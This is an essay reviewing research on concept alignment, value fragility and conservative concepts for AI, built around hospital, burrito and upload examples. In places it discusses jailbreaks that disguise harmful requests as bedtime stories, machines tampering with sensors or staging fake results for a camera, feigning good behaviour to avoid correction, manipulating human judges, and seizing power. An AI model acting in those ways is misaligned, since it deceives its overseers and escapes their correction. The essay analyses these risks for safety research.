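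A mismatch in concepts can also distort the values a machine infers when it learns what people want by watching them rather than being told. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave an early formal account of this in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They imagine a pedestrian waiting to cross a road while standing in a bike lane without realizing what it is. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about the bike lane might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

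Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals, looks for the goals that best explain what someone did. It usually assumes that the person understands the situation and acts sensibly. Rane and colleagues tested that assumption with simulated people walking through mazes. Each maze had two destinations and several large blocks. Some blocks had gaps that could be walked through, but not all of the simulated people noticed them.

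We can picture the mazes as streets where Alice is looking for coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In one maze she can easily reach the bakery, but in the other two it is in a courtyard that she can enter only through an unlocked building. Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the bakery once and the restaurant twice.

Some invented numbers show how an observer can go wrong. Suppose people go to the place they prefer 90% of the time if they think they can reach it, and if only one place seems reachable, they go there 90% of the time. An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings compares the probability of her three trips under each preference:

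prefers the bakery: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

prefers fast food: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

If the observer started with no opinion, it is now 90% confident that she prefers fast food. A second observer thinks Alice is equally likely to know or not know about the buildings. If she prefers the bakery but doesn't know, the probability of her trips is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Averaging this with 0.009, the probability if she does know, gives 0.369 for a preference for the bakery. The probability for a preference for fast food is 0.081 whether or not she knows, so the second observer concludes, correctly and with 82% confidence, that she prefers the bakery.

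The simulations gave similar results. When the walker hadn't noticed the gaps and couldn't reach the preferred destination without them, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while a method that inferred the walker's understanding and preferences together got it right. When the walker knew about the gaps, the two methods did about equally well.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked which destination each walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% answered correctly. In the difficult one, which required allowing for the walker's mistake, 70% did. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the method that accounted for the walker's understanding and at 0.76 with the standard one, although each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

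The successful method had an advantage that a machine would seldom have in practice. The researchers knew that gaps were the feature walkers might miss, built that possibility into the method, and told the participants about it. As Rane and colleagues acknowledge, real situations have countless features that people might overlook. The mismatch was also an ordinary factual mistake, which Alice would correct as soon as someone showed her the unlocked door. But people who disagree about whether an upload is a person may know all the same facts.

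### A bound that allows almost anything

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a machine can do if it ignores a person's concepts:

performance gap ≤ γ · R · m / (1 − γ)²

The discount rate γ is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. *R* is the largest possible reward per step, and *m* measures how far the person's expectations differ from what would really happen.

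Suppose γ is 0.9, *R* is 1 and *m* is 0.1, a small mismatch equivalent to misplacing 5% of the probability in the worst situation. The bound is then 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a machine that earned the maximum at every step would collect 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so the gap can never exceed 10. The bound therefore rules out only gaps between 9 and 10, and if *m* were 0.12 it would rule out nothing.

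The bound is more useful for short tasks. With γ at 0.5 and the same mismatch, the gap is at most 0.2 out of a possible 2. The bound is higher when the distant future matters more, because small misunderstandings have more time to accumulate. A high bound does not mean that small mismatches usually do serious damage, since it describes only the worst case.

### A small error with the worst possible result

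*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case where small errors do cause serious damage. People often choose things they dislike because those things lead to something they want. Someone who eats vegetables for their health may hate the taste, but a machine watching them could conclude that they enjoy vegetables. Its category of things the person values for their own sake would then include things that are only useful to them.

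Their model has an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the machine returns to the ordinary state and usually stays there for a long time. The unpleasant state is like packing, and the goal is like a holiday. Suppose a holiday is worth 100 and the whole cycle takes 100 days, one of them spent packing. The person gains 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or 0.99 a day.

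Suppose the machine mistakenly counts a day of packing as worth 5, a twentieth of the value of a holiday. By that count, the normal cycle is worth 105 / 100 = 1.05 a day and packing every day is worth 5 a day, so the machine packs forever. The person loses 1 a day, the worst possible result in this model.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. They also prove that a common way of learning from people's choices can cause this confusion. The method assumes that people choose for immediate satisfaction, so when they choose with the future in mind, it treats a promising state as good in itself.

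The proof about the worst result covers only the three-state model. The authors expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a machine can stay in an unpleasant but promising one. Without those features, the same error might do little harm.

### Do human-like representations help?

Researchers can measure how often people and machines classify things the same way. They can also compare which things each treats as similar, since similarity affects how each will extend a category to a new case.

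Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, begin with a teacher who describes a new object to a student by saying which of two familiar objects it is more like. If the two disagree about a fraction ε of such comparisons, the student needs more of them to place the object correctly. The number grows in proportion to

1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

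A student who disagrees with the teacher on 10% of comparisons needs roughly 1.9 times as many comparisons as a student who always agrees, and one who disagrees on 40% needs about 34 times as many. At 50% disagreement, the teacher's answers are useless. Above 50% they become useful again, because a student who knows that most of the answers are wrong can reverse them. So learning should be easiest when agreement is either very high or very low.

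Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with people, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 participants. The models most like people and those least like people learned new categories from a few examples better than those in between. The most human-like models also did better on misleading photographs and on sketches and paintings of familiar things, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs. Models that are equally accurate on typical images can therefore differ on unusual ones, and resemblance to people partly predicts which will do better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

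In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) ran a similar test on moral and social judgments instead of image labels. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Half of their 400 participants judged how similar pairs of actions were. The others rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty.

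Simple learning programs then took the place of a personal assistant. Each program used one language model's similarity judgments, tried 25 of the actions, and received the average human rating of each action as a reward. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without further feedback. For nine of the ten values, programs did better on the new actions when their similarity judgments were closer to people's. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness.

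Similarity between the new actions and the old ones mattered most, as the researchers had predicted mathematically. The correlation for morality was 0.77 when they measured only whether a program compared new actions with old ones as people do, and 0.50 when they measured only comparisons among the old actions. Similarly, for someone deciding about a brain-dead patient, whether the machine rates the patient as more like a sleeping person or a corpse matters more than how well it distinguishes sleeping people from corpses.

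Difficulty was the only one of the ten values for which resembling people gave no significant benefit on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person. The result also fits Yudkowsky's guess that machines would have trouble with concepts like "easy to understand", which depend on the thinker's own abilities. But he expected human values to cause similar trouble, and morality was one of the values that benefited most.

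The effect can be large. A program that used people's similarity judgments earned an average morality rating of 71 on the new actions and chose a bad one about 18 times in 1,000. A program that judged similarity by an irrelevant feature, the length of the actions' descriptions, earned 52 and chose a bad one about 438 times in 1,000. Even so, Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. All 50 actions came from the same source, so the new ones were not very different from the old. Chat models that played the game directly made almost no bad choices, so resembling people more closely could have helped them only a little.

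In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their behavior on 66 values from the document that Anthropic uses to guide its models. They wanted to predict which other values a model would also come to follow more. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted this, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.45. So even if people and a model agree on the definitions of two values, we still can't predict much about how training on one will affect the other from that agreement.

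*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model on the same 251,334 human moral judgments. The first taught the model to give the answers people gave. The second did not train the model's answers, but adjusted its internal representations so that it treated actions as similar when people had judged them to be similar kinds of right or wrong. The researchers then tried to trick the models into helping with harmful requests, for example by disguising a request as a grandmother's bedtime story. The table shows how often the attacks in one standard test succeeded.

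| Model | Before training | After training on answers | After training on similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 37.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 21.3% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

A designer who chose between the two training methods by agreement with human verdicts would have picked the less safe one. Training on answers taught the four models to match between 69% and 78% of new human judgments, but it also made all of them easier to trick. Training on similarities made all four harder to trick, though it improved their moral judgments only slightly, if at all.

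The three Qwen models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, and the human judgments don't explain all of the improvement. In a control run on the smallest model, Li and colleagues shuffled the judgments so that most no longer belonged to the right action, and successful attacks still fell by about a fifth as much. The internal match with people remained weak, with the correlation rising from about 0.05 to no more than 0.28. Most people would also immediately recognize the requests in these tests as harmful once they saw through the disguise, which is not true of a request to switch off an upload.

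## Could a nearly right boundary be good enough?

A quantilizer limits the damage a faulty category can do by limiting how hard the machine searches. Some people expect the most powerful machines to search without such a limit, and have long argued that those machines would need values almost identical to ours.

### Why a small omission might cost nearly everything

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what causes them, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He thinks all three futures would be almost worthless, though not every omission would be this bad.

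Yudkowsky would welcome a future that did not look human, with strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he expects such a future only if something values it enough to bring it about. He doubts that high intelligence alone would lead a machine to see endless repetition as pointless. He argues that most machines that maximize a goal would explore only while exploring improved their results, then repeat the best option they had found. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and once a machine without that quirk controlled everything, nothing would be left that wanted to bring novelty back.

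The example of a mind without experiences also shows how a misplaced boundary could do the same damage as a missing value. Until recently, everything that made discoveries was conscious, so a category of "worthwhile lives" learned from past examples would fit those examples equally well whether or not it required consciousness. If uploads turned out not to be conscious, a machine whose category included them could fill the future with uploads that experience nothing.

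Even Yudkowsky did not think every detail had to match. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities that would be worst to lose. It adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three.

In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) explains how people can agree on ordinary cases and still want very different futures. A child learns the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. But Scandinavian countries come first in surveys where people rate their lives, while Latin American countries come first in surveys of positive emotions. Two people who learned the word from the same examples may disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. They might agree on 99.9% of other questions and never discover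 that they mean different things by the word.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. He compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. But he suggests that with unlimited power, a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer would have everyone sing God's praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

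Imperfect correlation alone would not produce such a split. Suppose two people's scores for possible futures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. A future that ranks one in a million for the first person is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Such futures average 0.9 × 4.75 ≈ 4.3 standard deviations above average for the second person, who would be delighted with them. Alexander notes this problem with his own title, since the person with the strongest arms still has a good grip, while a utilitarian's best future may be abominable to a religious believer. The strict view therefore depends on the two sets of values diverging completely in unfamiliar situations, which is a stronger assumption than a slight mismatch.

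In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. If this is true, it also applies to people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) describes a utilitarian and a Christian who work together to reduce poverty but would each consider the other's ideal future a catastrophe. It also allows that people might agree after enough reflection.

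### A region of acceptable values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from human disagreement. If people's values would still differ after long reflection, human values are a region rather than a single point. Letting a machine with values inside that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting another person decide it. Grace admits that this could still be a great loss to someone who strongly preferred their own values. Incentives can also make machines behave well across a larger region of values, since even very bad people mostly behave when it is in their interest. That larger region probably shrinks as the machine becomes more capable.

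So Grace thinks someone has to show that a machine's values will be too far from ours, not just imperfect, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

Grace compares values with faces to suggest that the distance may be small. Human faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet a program trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from many examples makes different mistakes. Grace also asks what a catastrophic near miss would look like, and whether the machine would have a slightly different concept of justice or value satisfaction a little too highly compared with joy.

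Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the machine's estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. The machine chooses the outcome with the highest U′, so

U(chosen) ≥ U′(chosen) − ε ≥ U′(best) − ε ≥ U(best) − 2ε

The machine loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. But ε has to cover every possible outcome, including those no test contains. Jenner and Treutlein expect machines to be nearly right about situations people understand and completely wrong about some others. Their example is a machine that tampers with the sensors its designers rely on, so that everything seems fine when it is not. Designers who reward what looks good to them may teach the machine to value that outcome highly. This is a good answer to Grace's question, because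 the machine's values could match ours in every case where the sensors worked.

They also object to the comparison with faces, because a face generator imitates existing faces, while a machine meant to outperform people has to search for options better than any in its examples. When researchers search for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest, the result does not look like a face. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* also predicts that a strong search will push a machine far from the cases it learned from, where values that had been good enough may fail.

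A generator asked for its most typical face does produce an ordinary one. The comparison therefore supports Grace's view of machines that imitate good examples, and her critics' view of machines that search for the highest score. It is also too generous, because almost anyone can spot a face without a nose, but people are much worse at recognizing a bad plan for the world.

### Following instructions without sharing values

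*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument as three premises: current training methods will give machines a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards; the world that best satisfies those drives would be one that people consider worthless; and a superintelligent machine could take over and create that world. He regards this as a version of the older argument that a machine's values must be exactly right.

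He agrees that if a machine pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough, the result would be nearly worthless to us, and that current methods would probably not get such a goal exactly right. But he denies that designers should try to build a machine with a goal like that. He thinks they need one that follows instructions and does not "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power.

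Sharing our values exactly would not guarantee this. A machine with perfect long-term values would probably take over if it could do so easily, because it could then do more good. Full agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of safety Carlsmith wants.

He instead wants motives that apply to the machine's own actions. An honest machine of this kind checks whether what it is about to say is a lie, and if so does not say it, even if one lie now would prevent it from telling five later. It does not try to minimize the number of lies in the world, so it has no reason to seek power in order to prevent them. It also does not need to look for the most honest thing it could say. It rejects dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds.

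Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which he thinks requires a less accurate concept of "cat" than creating the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses.

### Concepts learned early, and motives that generalize strangely

Carlsmith also doubts that machines' motives will be as strange as the book predicts. Language models learn from human text what "honesty", "harmlessness" and "helpfulness" mean, before further training shapes what they do. Evolution could not make early humans want to maximize their number of descendants as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Designers, however, can try to attach a machine's motives to concepts it already has. Carlsmith acknowledges that a machine can know a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks knowing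 the concept makes the motive more likely.

He finds some support in how often models given simple training behave well in situations that training did not cover. He complains that people who treat a chatbot's strange outbursts as evidence that alignment is hard seldom treat the absence of outbursts as evidence that it is easier. Still, he finds it plausible that current models have quite alien motives, partly because researchers testing models for deception have recorded disturbing reasoning.

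He therefore asks what would follow if the motives were alien. He imagines one machine that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that led to the same behavior throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second machine will behave oddly in some situations, but anyone who argues that it is dangerous must show that it will actually face such situations and that its odd behavior in them will involve seizing power. Carlsmith thinks the book establishes neither. He knows of arguments that a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless world, but of no comparable argument that a slightly wrong rule against going rogue leads to a takeover.

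Yudkowsky's position has changed too. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book relies little on the old fragility claim because current methods are too poor to produce a near miss. He expects a machine to get parts of our values roughly right in training, but the options it ranks highest outside training to be far from what its designers hoped for.

Carlsmith discusses a weakness in his rules. If a machine also pursues an ambitious goal, it will look for plans that its rules fail to forbid. It may find a way to take over without telling anything it classifies as a lie. Suppose 100 harmful plans would each serve the goal better than any harmless one, and the machine's rules reject each harmful plan 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the machine will then choose a harmful plan.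 If only two harmful plans are available, the chance is about 2%. A nearly right rule is much safer when the machine has few ways to do harm, which is why Carlsmith also wants to restrict what machines can do.

Stricter rules may make a machine useless if it puts too much weight on avoiding any possible violation. A change in the machine's picture of the world could also alter what its rules cover, as happened to the goals in de Blanc's models. A power-seeking machine may behave well in tests only to avoid correction. Carlsmith thinks strange motives make all of this harder to predict. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about moderately capable machines, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in a superintelligent one. He wants early machines to help find an alternative.

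### People already trust others who draw different lines

Someone can appoint a sister to make their medical decisions even if the two would disagree about some patients in a vegetative state. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty but would apply the word differently in far-fetched cases. If we trust Sally in an unusual situation, Bob's different use of the word does not by itself show that he would be dishonest there.

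This is good evidence that people can safely delegate a decision to one another without agreeing on every boundary, but weaker evidence that they can safely delegate one to a machine. The sister decides about one patient, the law limits what she may do, and she has known the patient for decades. Carlsmith agrees that machines differ from people more than people differ from one another. He would also worry more about small differences between Bob and Sally if one of them were going to run the universe. No one has ever had unlimited power, so we don't know how well a slightly different person would use it.

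### What divides the two sides, in one hospital

Suppose a machine helps run an intensive care unit overnight. It watches the monitors, orders supplies and suggests who should get the next free bed. One patient on a ventilator is brain dead. The machine's category of living patients excludes her, but her family insists that she is alive.

If doctors make all decisions about ventilators, the mismatch may hardly matter. An instruction never to change a ventilator's settings without a doctor's order protects the patient whether or not the assistant counts her as alive. This is the kind of safety Carlsmith has in mind, and "a doctor's order" has a much clearer boundary than "alive". The category still matters when the assistant suggests who should get a bed, but the harm is limited to a few patients.

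A machine that shaped a country's health care for fifty years would be different. Suppose a government told it to maximize the number of living patients, and it counted any body with a beating heart as living. Brain-dead bodies can survive for years and cannot refuse treatment, so the machine might fill the hospitals with them. That would be a national version of Yudkowsky's future without experiences.

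People disagree about where between these two jobs the danger begins. Grace points out that people seldom plan a century ahead, so there may be little demand for machines that do. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a goal a few years away is distant enough to be dangerous if a machine could take over within a year. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* adds that short-term goals could turn into long-term ones as a machine modifies itself. An assistant that works one night at a time and cannot modify itself is well short of either danger.

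The tolerant view also depends on people noticing mistakes and being able to reverse them. If the assistant wrongly keeps a ventilator running, doctors can switch it off in the morning, though another patient may have needed the bed. If it wrongly switches the ventilator off, doctors may be unable to reverse the harm. Some mistakes would also be hard to notice. If the assistant gave the patient's alarms the lowest priority, she might die of an infection without anyone connecting her death to the software, and staff who already considered her dead would be unlikely to investigate.

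Testing can help. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, proposes first making sure that a machine follows instructions when it has no opportunity to go rogue, and that it is not faking good behavior. The remaining problem is whether it will still follow them when it does have the opportunity. Similarly, a hospital could have a nurse approve every action the assistant takes for the first month. But a small unit might have no brain-dead patients that month, and the nurse's approvals would then be little evidence of how the assistant would treat one.

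The number of systems making decisions also matters. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that a world with many powerful AI systems would tend to be safer than a world with one. *The value of moral diversity* describes both costs and benefits of sharing power among people with many different values. One benefit is that they can trade, each giving way on what matters less to them.

Using several systems makes the patient safer only if they can stop one another. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to withdraw her treatment, and their errors are independent. If two systems must both agree to withdraw it, the chance of a mistake falls to 0.25%. If any one of ten can act alone, it rises to about 40%. Ten copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake, so requiring their agreement would protect her little better than relying on one.

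## Can a machine avoid borderline cases or ask about them?

Requiring two systems to agree before either withdraws treatment helps only if at least one of them judges the doubtful patient correctly. Designers could instead try to stop a machine from deciding doubtful cases on its own. It could refuse to put anything unusual in a category, or ask a person whenever its examples don't settle the answer. It could also work out several ways to extend the category and look for an action that is acceptable under all of them.

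### Staying close to the examples

Suppose someone tells a machine that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", but it also accepts −1 and 9 to the power 999, which are very unlike the examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses these numbers to introduce conservative concepts, simple rules that fit the examples and accept as few other cases as possible. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" accepts seven. A list of the four examples accepts even fewer, but it is not a simple rule, and a machine using it could never accept anything new.

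In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same choice for a machine that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it learns the simplest concept, it may make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper. If it learns the narrowest, it may make none, since it cannot copy the examples exactly. The designers want a fairly average screwdriver, but Taylor and colleagues are not sure that a reasonable middle has a general definition.

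Arbital's main example is a machine that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that separates the two groups will not exclude poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it "no", but the machine might still accept one containing ricin, then one containing radioactive iodine. To rule out every danger this way, they would have to think of every danger. A conservative concept instead stays close to the five burritos in all respects, including their ingredients. Because none of them was poisonous, it should exclude even poisons that nobody thought of.

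A commenter on Arbital suggested that a more familiar technique, penalizing a machine 100 times as heavily for wrongly accepting something as for wrongly rejecting it, would achieve the same result. But if the examples include no poisoned burritos, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos is never penalized for doing so, however heavy the penalty.

The rule also has to apply to burritos themselves, not to how they look. If a machine sees its examples only through a camera, a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one, and both would fit a narrow concept of burrito *images*. The machine therefore has to infer what caused each image and draw its boundary around the causes, which is difficult. Taylor and colleagues imagine a machine that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room, but instead holds a printed picture of one in front of the camera and puts a rock of the right weight on the scale.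 Similarly, a hospital monitor can show a healthy pulse whether or not the patient's brain is working.

Designers can apply the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, rather than build one out of molecules. If an unusual step seemed much better than the usual one, the machine could flag it for a person to check.

### What a search can find inside a narrow rule

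A narrow rule accepts fewer bad cases, but a strong search may still find one. Suppose the person with the numbers was thinking of primes and the machine learned "odd numbers from 3 to 19". Two of the nine numbers it accepts, 9 and 15, are not prime. If the machine picks one of the nine at random, it will be wrong 22% of the time. But if it looks for the number with the most divisors, it will always pick 15.

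In Arbital's more disturbing example, a machine with a conservative concept of smiling would make real people smile with pleasure instead of making molecular smiley faces. It would use familiar means, which could include giving people heroin. Arbital counts this as closer to what the designers wanted, but not as a solution.

One possible fix is to treat a case as unusual if it is the only one inside the concept with the special property the search is looking for. That would exclude 15. But anything a machine selects is special in at least one way, because the machine selected it, and according to Arbital, this would probably cause strange problems. Choosing at random among good options, as a quantilizer does, would also help.

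### Narrow for making, wide for protecting

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a MIRI talk by Jessica Taylor, uses sandwiches as an example. A conservative machine will wrongly reject some good sandwiches, and Taylor accepts this in order to exclude toxic ones. Nobody is harmed when a machine doesn't make an odd sandwich. But when belonging to a category protects people, wrongly excluding someone can kill them.

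In the earlier example with three features, the designers labelled a healthy person, a stone and a corpse, which left five combinations open. Both the narrowest and the widest concept of "living person" decide all five. The narrowest excludes them, so the machine could switch off the brain-dead patient's ventilator and delete the upload. The widest includes them, so the machine would protect the patient and the upload, but also the dog and the brainless organism.

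A sensible policy is to use a narrow concept for things a machine should produce and a wide one for things it must not harm. One instruction may need both. In the earlier example, a government tells a machine to maximize the number of living patients. If the machine uses only a wide concept of "living patient", it may fill the hospitals with brain-dead bodies. If it uses only a narrow one, it may disconnect all of them to free their beds. If it uses the narrow concept to count its successes and the wide one to decide whom it may not disconnect, it has no reason to accumulate brain-dead bodies and is not allowed to disconnect them.

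A wide concept of who is protected works until two protected patients need the same ventilator, which happens more often as the concept gets wider. The concept can't determine who should get the ventilator because it covers both patients, and treating them equally may mean that a patient who would have recovered dies.

People sometimes avoid a borderline case by making sure it never exists. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, says that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are fairly clearly separated from everything else. He says the idea would be more complicated if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. He suggests that we can draw the boundary generously in such cases or decide not to create them. The stem-cell researchers who forbid growing an embryo model until it might be viable have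 chosen the second option. That option isn't available for cases that already exist, such as patients on ventilators.

### Asking when the rules disagree

A machine that keeps several possible rules can tell when its examples do not settle a case. Taylor and colleagues call this "inductive ambiguity identification". In their version of the tank detector story, every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, so a rule based on brightness fits the examples as well as one based on the type of tank. When the machine sees an American tank in sunshine, the two rules give different answers, so it asks a person, whose answer eliminates one of them.

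In "Knows What It Knows" learning, a machine starts with a set of candidate rules. For each new case, it either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know", in which case a person supplies a label. It fails if it ever gives a seriously wrong answer, so it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and it discards rules that don't fit the labels it receives. MIRI explains that a machine can succeed this way with high probability, and without asking too many questions, if it starts with a small set of candidates or a simple enough kind of rule. The method also provides a conservative concept, which Taylor and colleagues suggest defining as everything the machine can accept without any ambiguity.

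Adding features can make the number of questions unmanageable. The example with three features needs five answers, one for each open combination. Thirty yes-or-no features give 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion. Someone who answered one question per second, day and night, would need 34 years to cover them all.

A machine that assumes that the right rule is a list of required features needs only 30 questions to find it. It starts with a healthy person, changes one feature at a time and asks whether the result is still a living person. If the answer is no, the feature is required.

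That assumption can fail without anybody noticing. Suppose the designers count anything that has human biology and *either* a breathing body *or* a working brain. They have shown the machine a healthy person and a stone, but no corpse. The machine asks about three cases:

- a brain-dead patient on a ventilator, and the designers answer yes
- a human brain kept alive outside its body, and they answer yes
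- a dog, and they answer no

The machine infers that human biology is the only requirement. No other list of required features fits the answers, so it asks no more questions and classifies the next corpse as a living person. The designers answered every question correctly, but the machine failed because its candidate rules did not include the one they had in mind.

Taylor and colleagues regard this as a serious limit, because the guarantees hold only if one of the candidates is correct. A version of the method tolerates a missing rule, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple kinds of rule. A missing feature causes the same problem, since a machine that cannot distinguish a frozen brain from a corpse will not ask about it.

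The answers may not be stable either, because people often change their minds about borderline cases. A machine that asks one person once will record a definite label for a case that person has no firm opinion about.

### "Ask", "me" and "say yes"

In 2008, Yudkowsky anticipated that someone would try to fix the paperclip machine by telling it to ask its designer whether something is a paperclip and see whether the designer says yes. He replied only with a hint, repeating the words "ask", "me" and "say yes" in quotation marks. Each of these is also a category whose boundary the machine has to learn.

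In a typical case of asking, the machine shows its designer a molecular paperclip, explains what it is and waits for an answer. But it might also ask in technical language that the designer only half understands, or ask 500 times until the designer gives in. "Me" might include anyone logged in to the designer's account, the designer after a stroke, or an upload of the designer that the machine has edited. "Say yes" might include a sarcastic yes or one given under threat. Taylor and colleagues worry that a machine whose goal is to do what a trusted person would have done might perform brain surgery on that person to find out more precisely what they would have done.

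The wording of a question can bias the answer, even when the question is honest. Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes is said to have replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In his 2026 essay *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, Armstrong retells the story with Diogenes gripping "a small pale fellow" by the neck and arguing that the fellow is too stupid to be human. When Armstrong gave this version to Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable, the model pointed out the resemblance to the old story and recommended using a chicken instead, but did not identify the fellow as a chicken.

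This is not a very convincing test of the model. A commenter points out that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on, and most people who read the same words would probably also picture a man. Asking about borderline cases raises the same problem, because whoever writes the question chooses which features to mention. A doctor who reads that a patient is "warm, with a strong pulse" may give a different answer from one who reads that the same patient "has no brain function".

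The regress does not have to go on forever. A machine in a hospital cannot choose which patients arrive, so it cannot avoid borderline cases of "living person", but it can nearly always find a typical way to ask about them. It can do this by using a narrow concept of asking, in which it puts the question on a standard form to a doctor on duty and treats anything except a plain written answer as no answer.

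This is much less reassuring if the machine benefits from hearing "yes". It would then search through the ordinary ways of asking and choose the one most likely to get that answer, just as the number machine searched the odd numbers and found 15. MIRI describes a system that writes stories for a human judge and could manipulate or coerce the judge into giving a bad story a high score. The machine should therefore benefit equally from either answer, which is hard to arrange when it is asking whether it may carry out its plan.

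### Extending the concept

Human concepts often survive a change in how people understand the world. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) want machines to be able to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. Armstrong, a co-author, told AXRP that the results vary. Energy had one clear successor after Einstein's theory of relativity. Temperature had two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. "Earth" and "fire", as used in ancient Greek physics, had none. His favorite moral example is the sentence "all men are created equal". Its writers did not have votes for women in mind, but he thinks the sentence extends fairly directly to them.

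In this method, the machine first generates several continuations of a concept that all fit its examples, then chooses among them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) explains this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort them by animal and another by background. If the machine finds both, a single label for a cow in the desert shows which one the designers wanted. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* sets a similar test with faces that have words written on them. The expression and the word always match in training but conflict later. The machine has to produce both an emotion classifier and a text classifier before it asks which is right.

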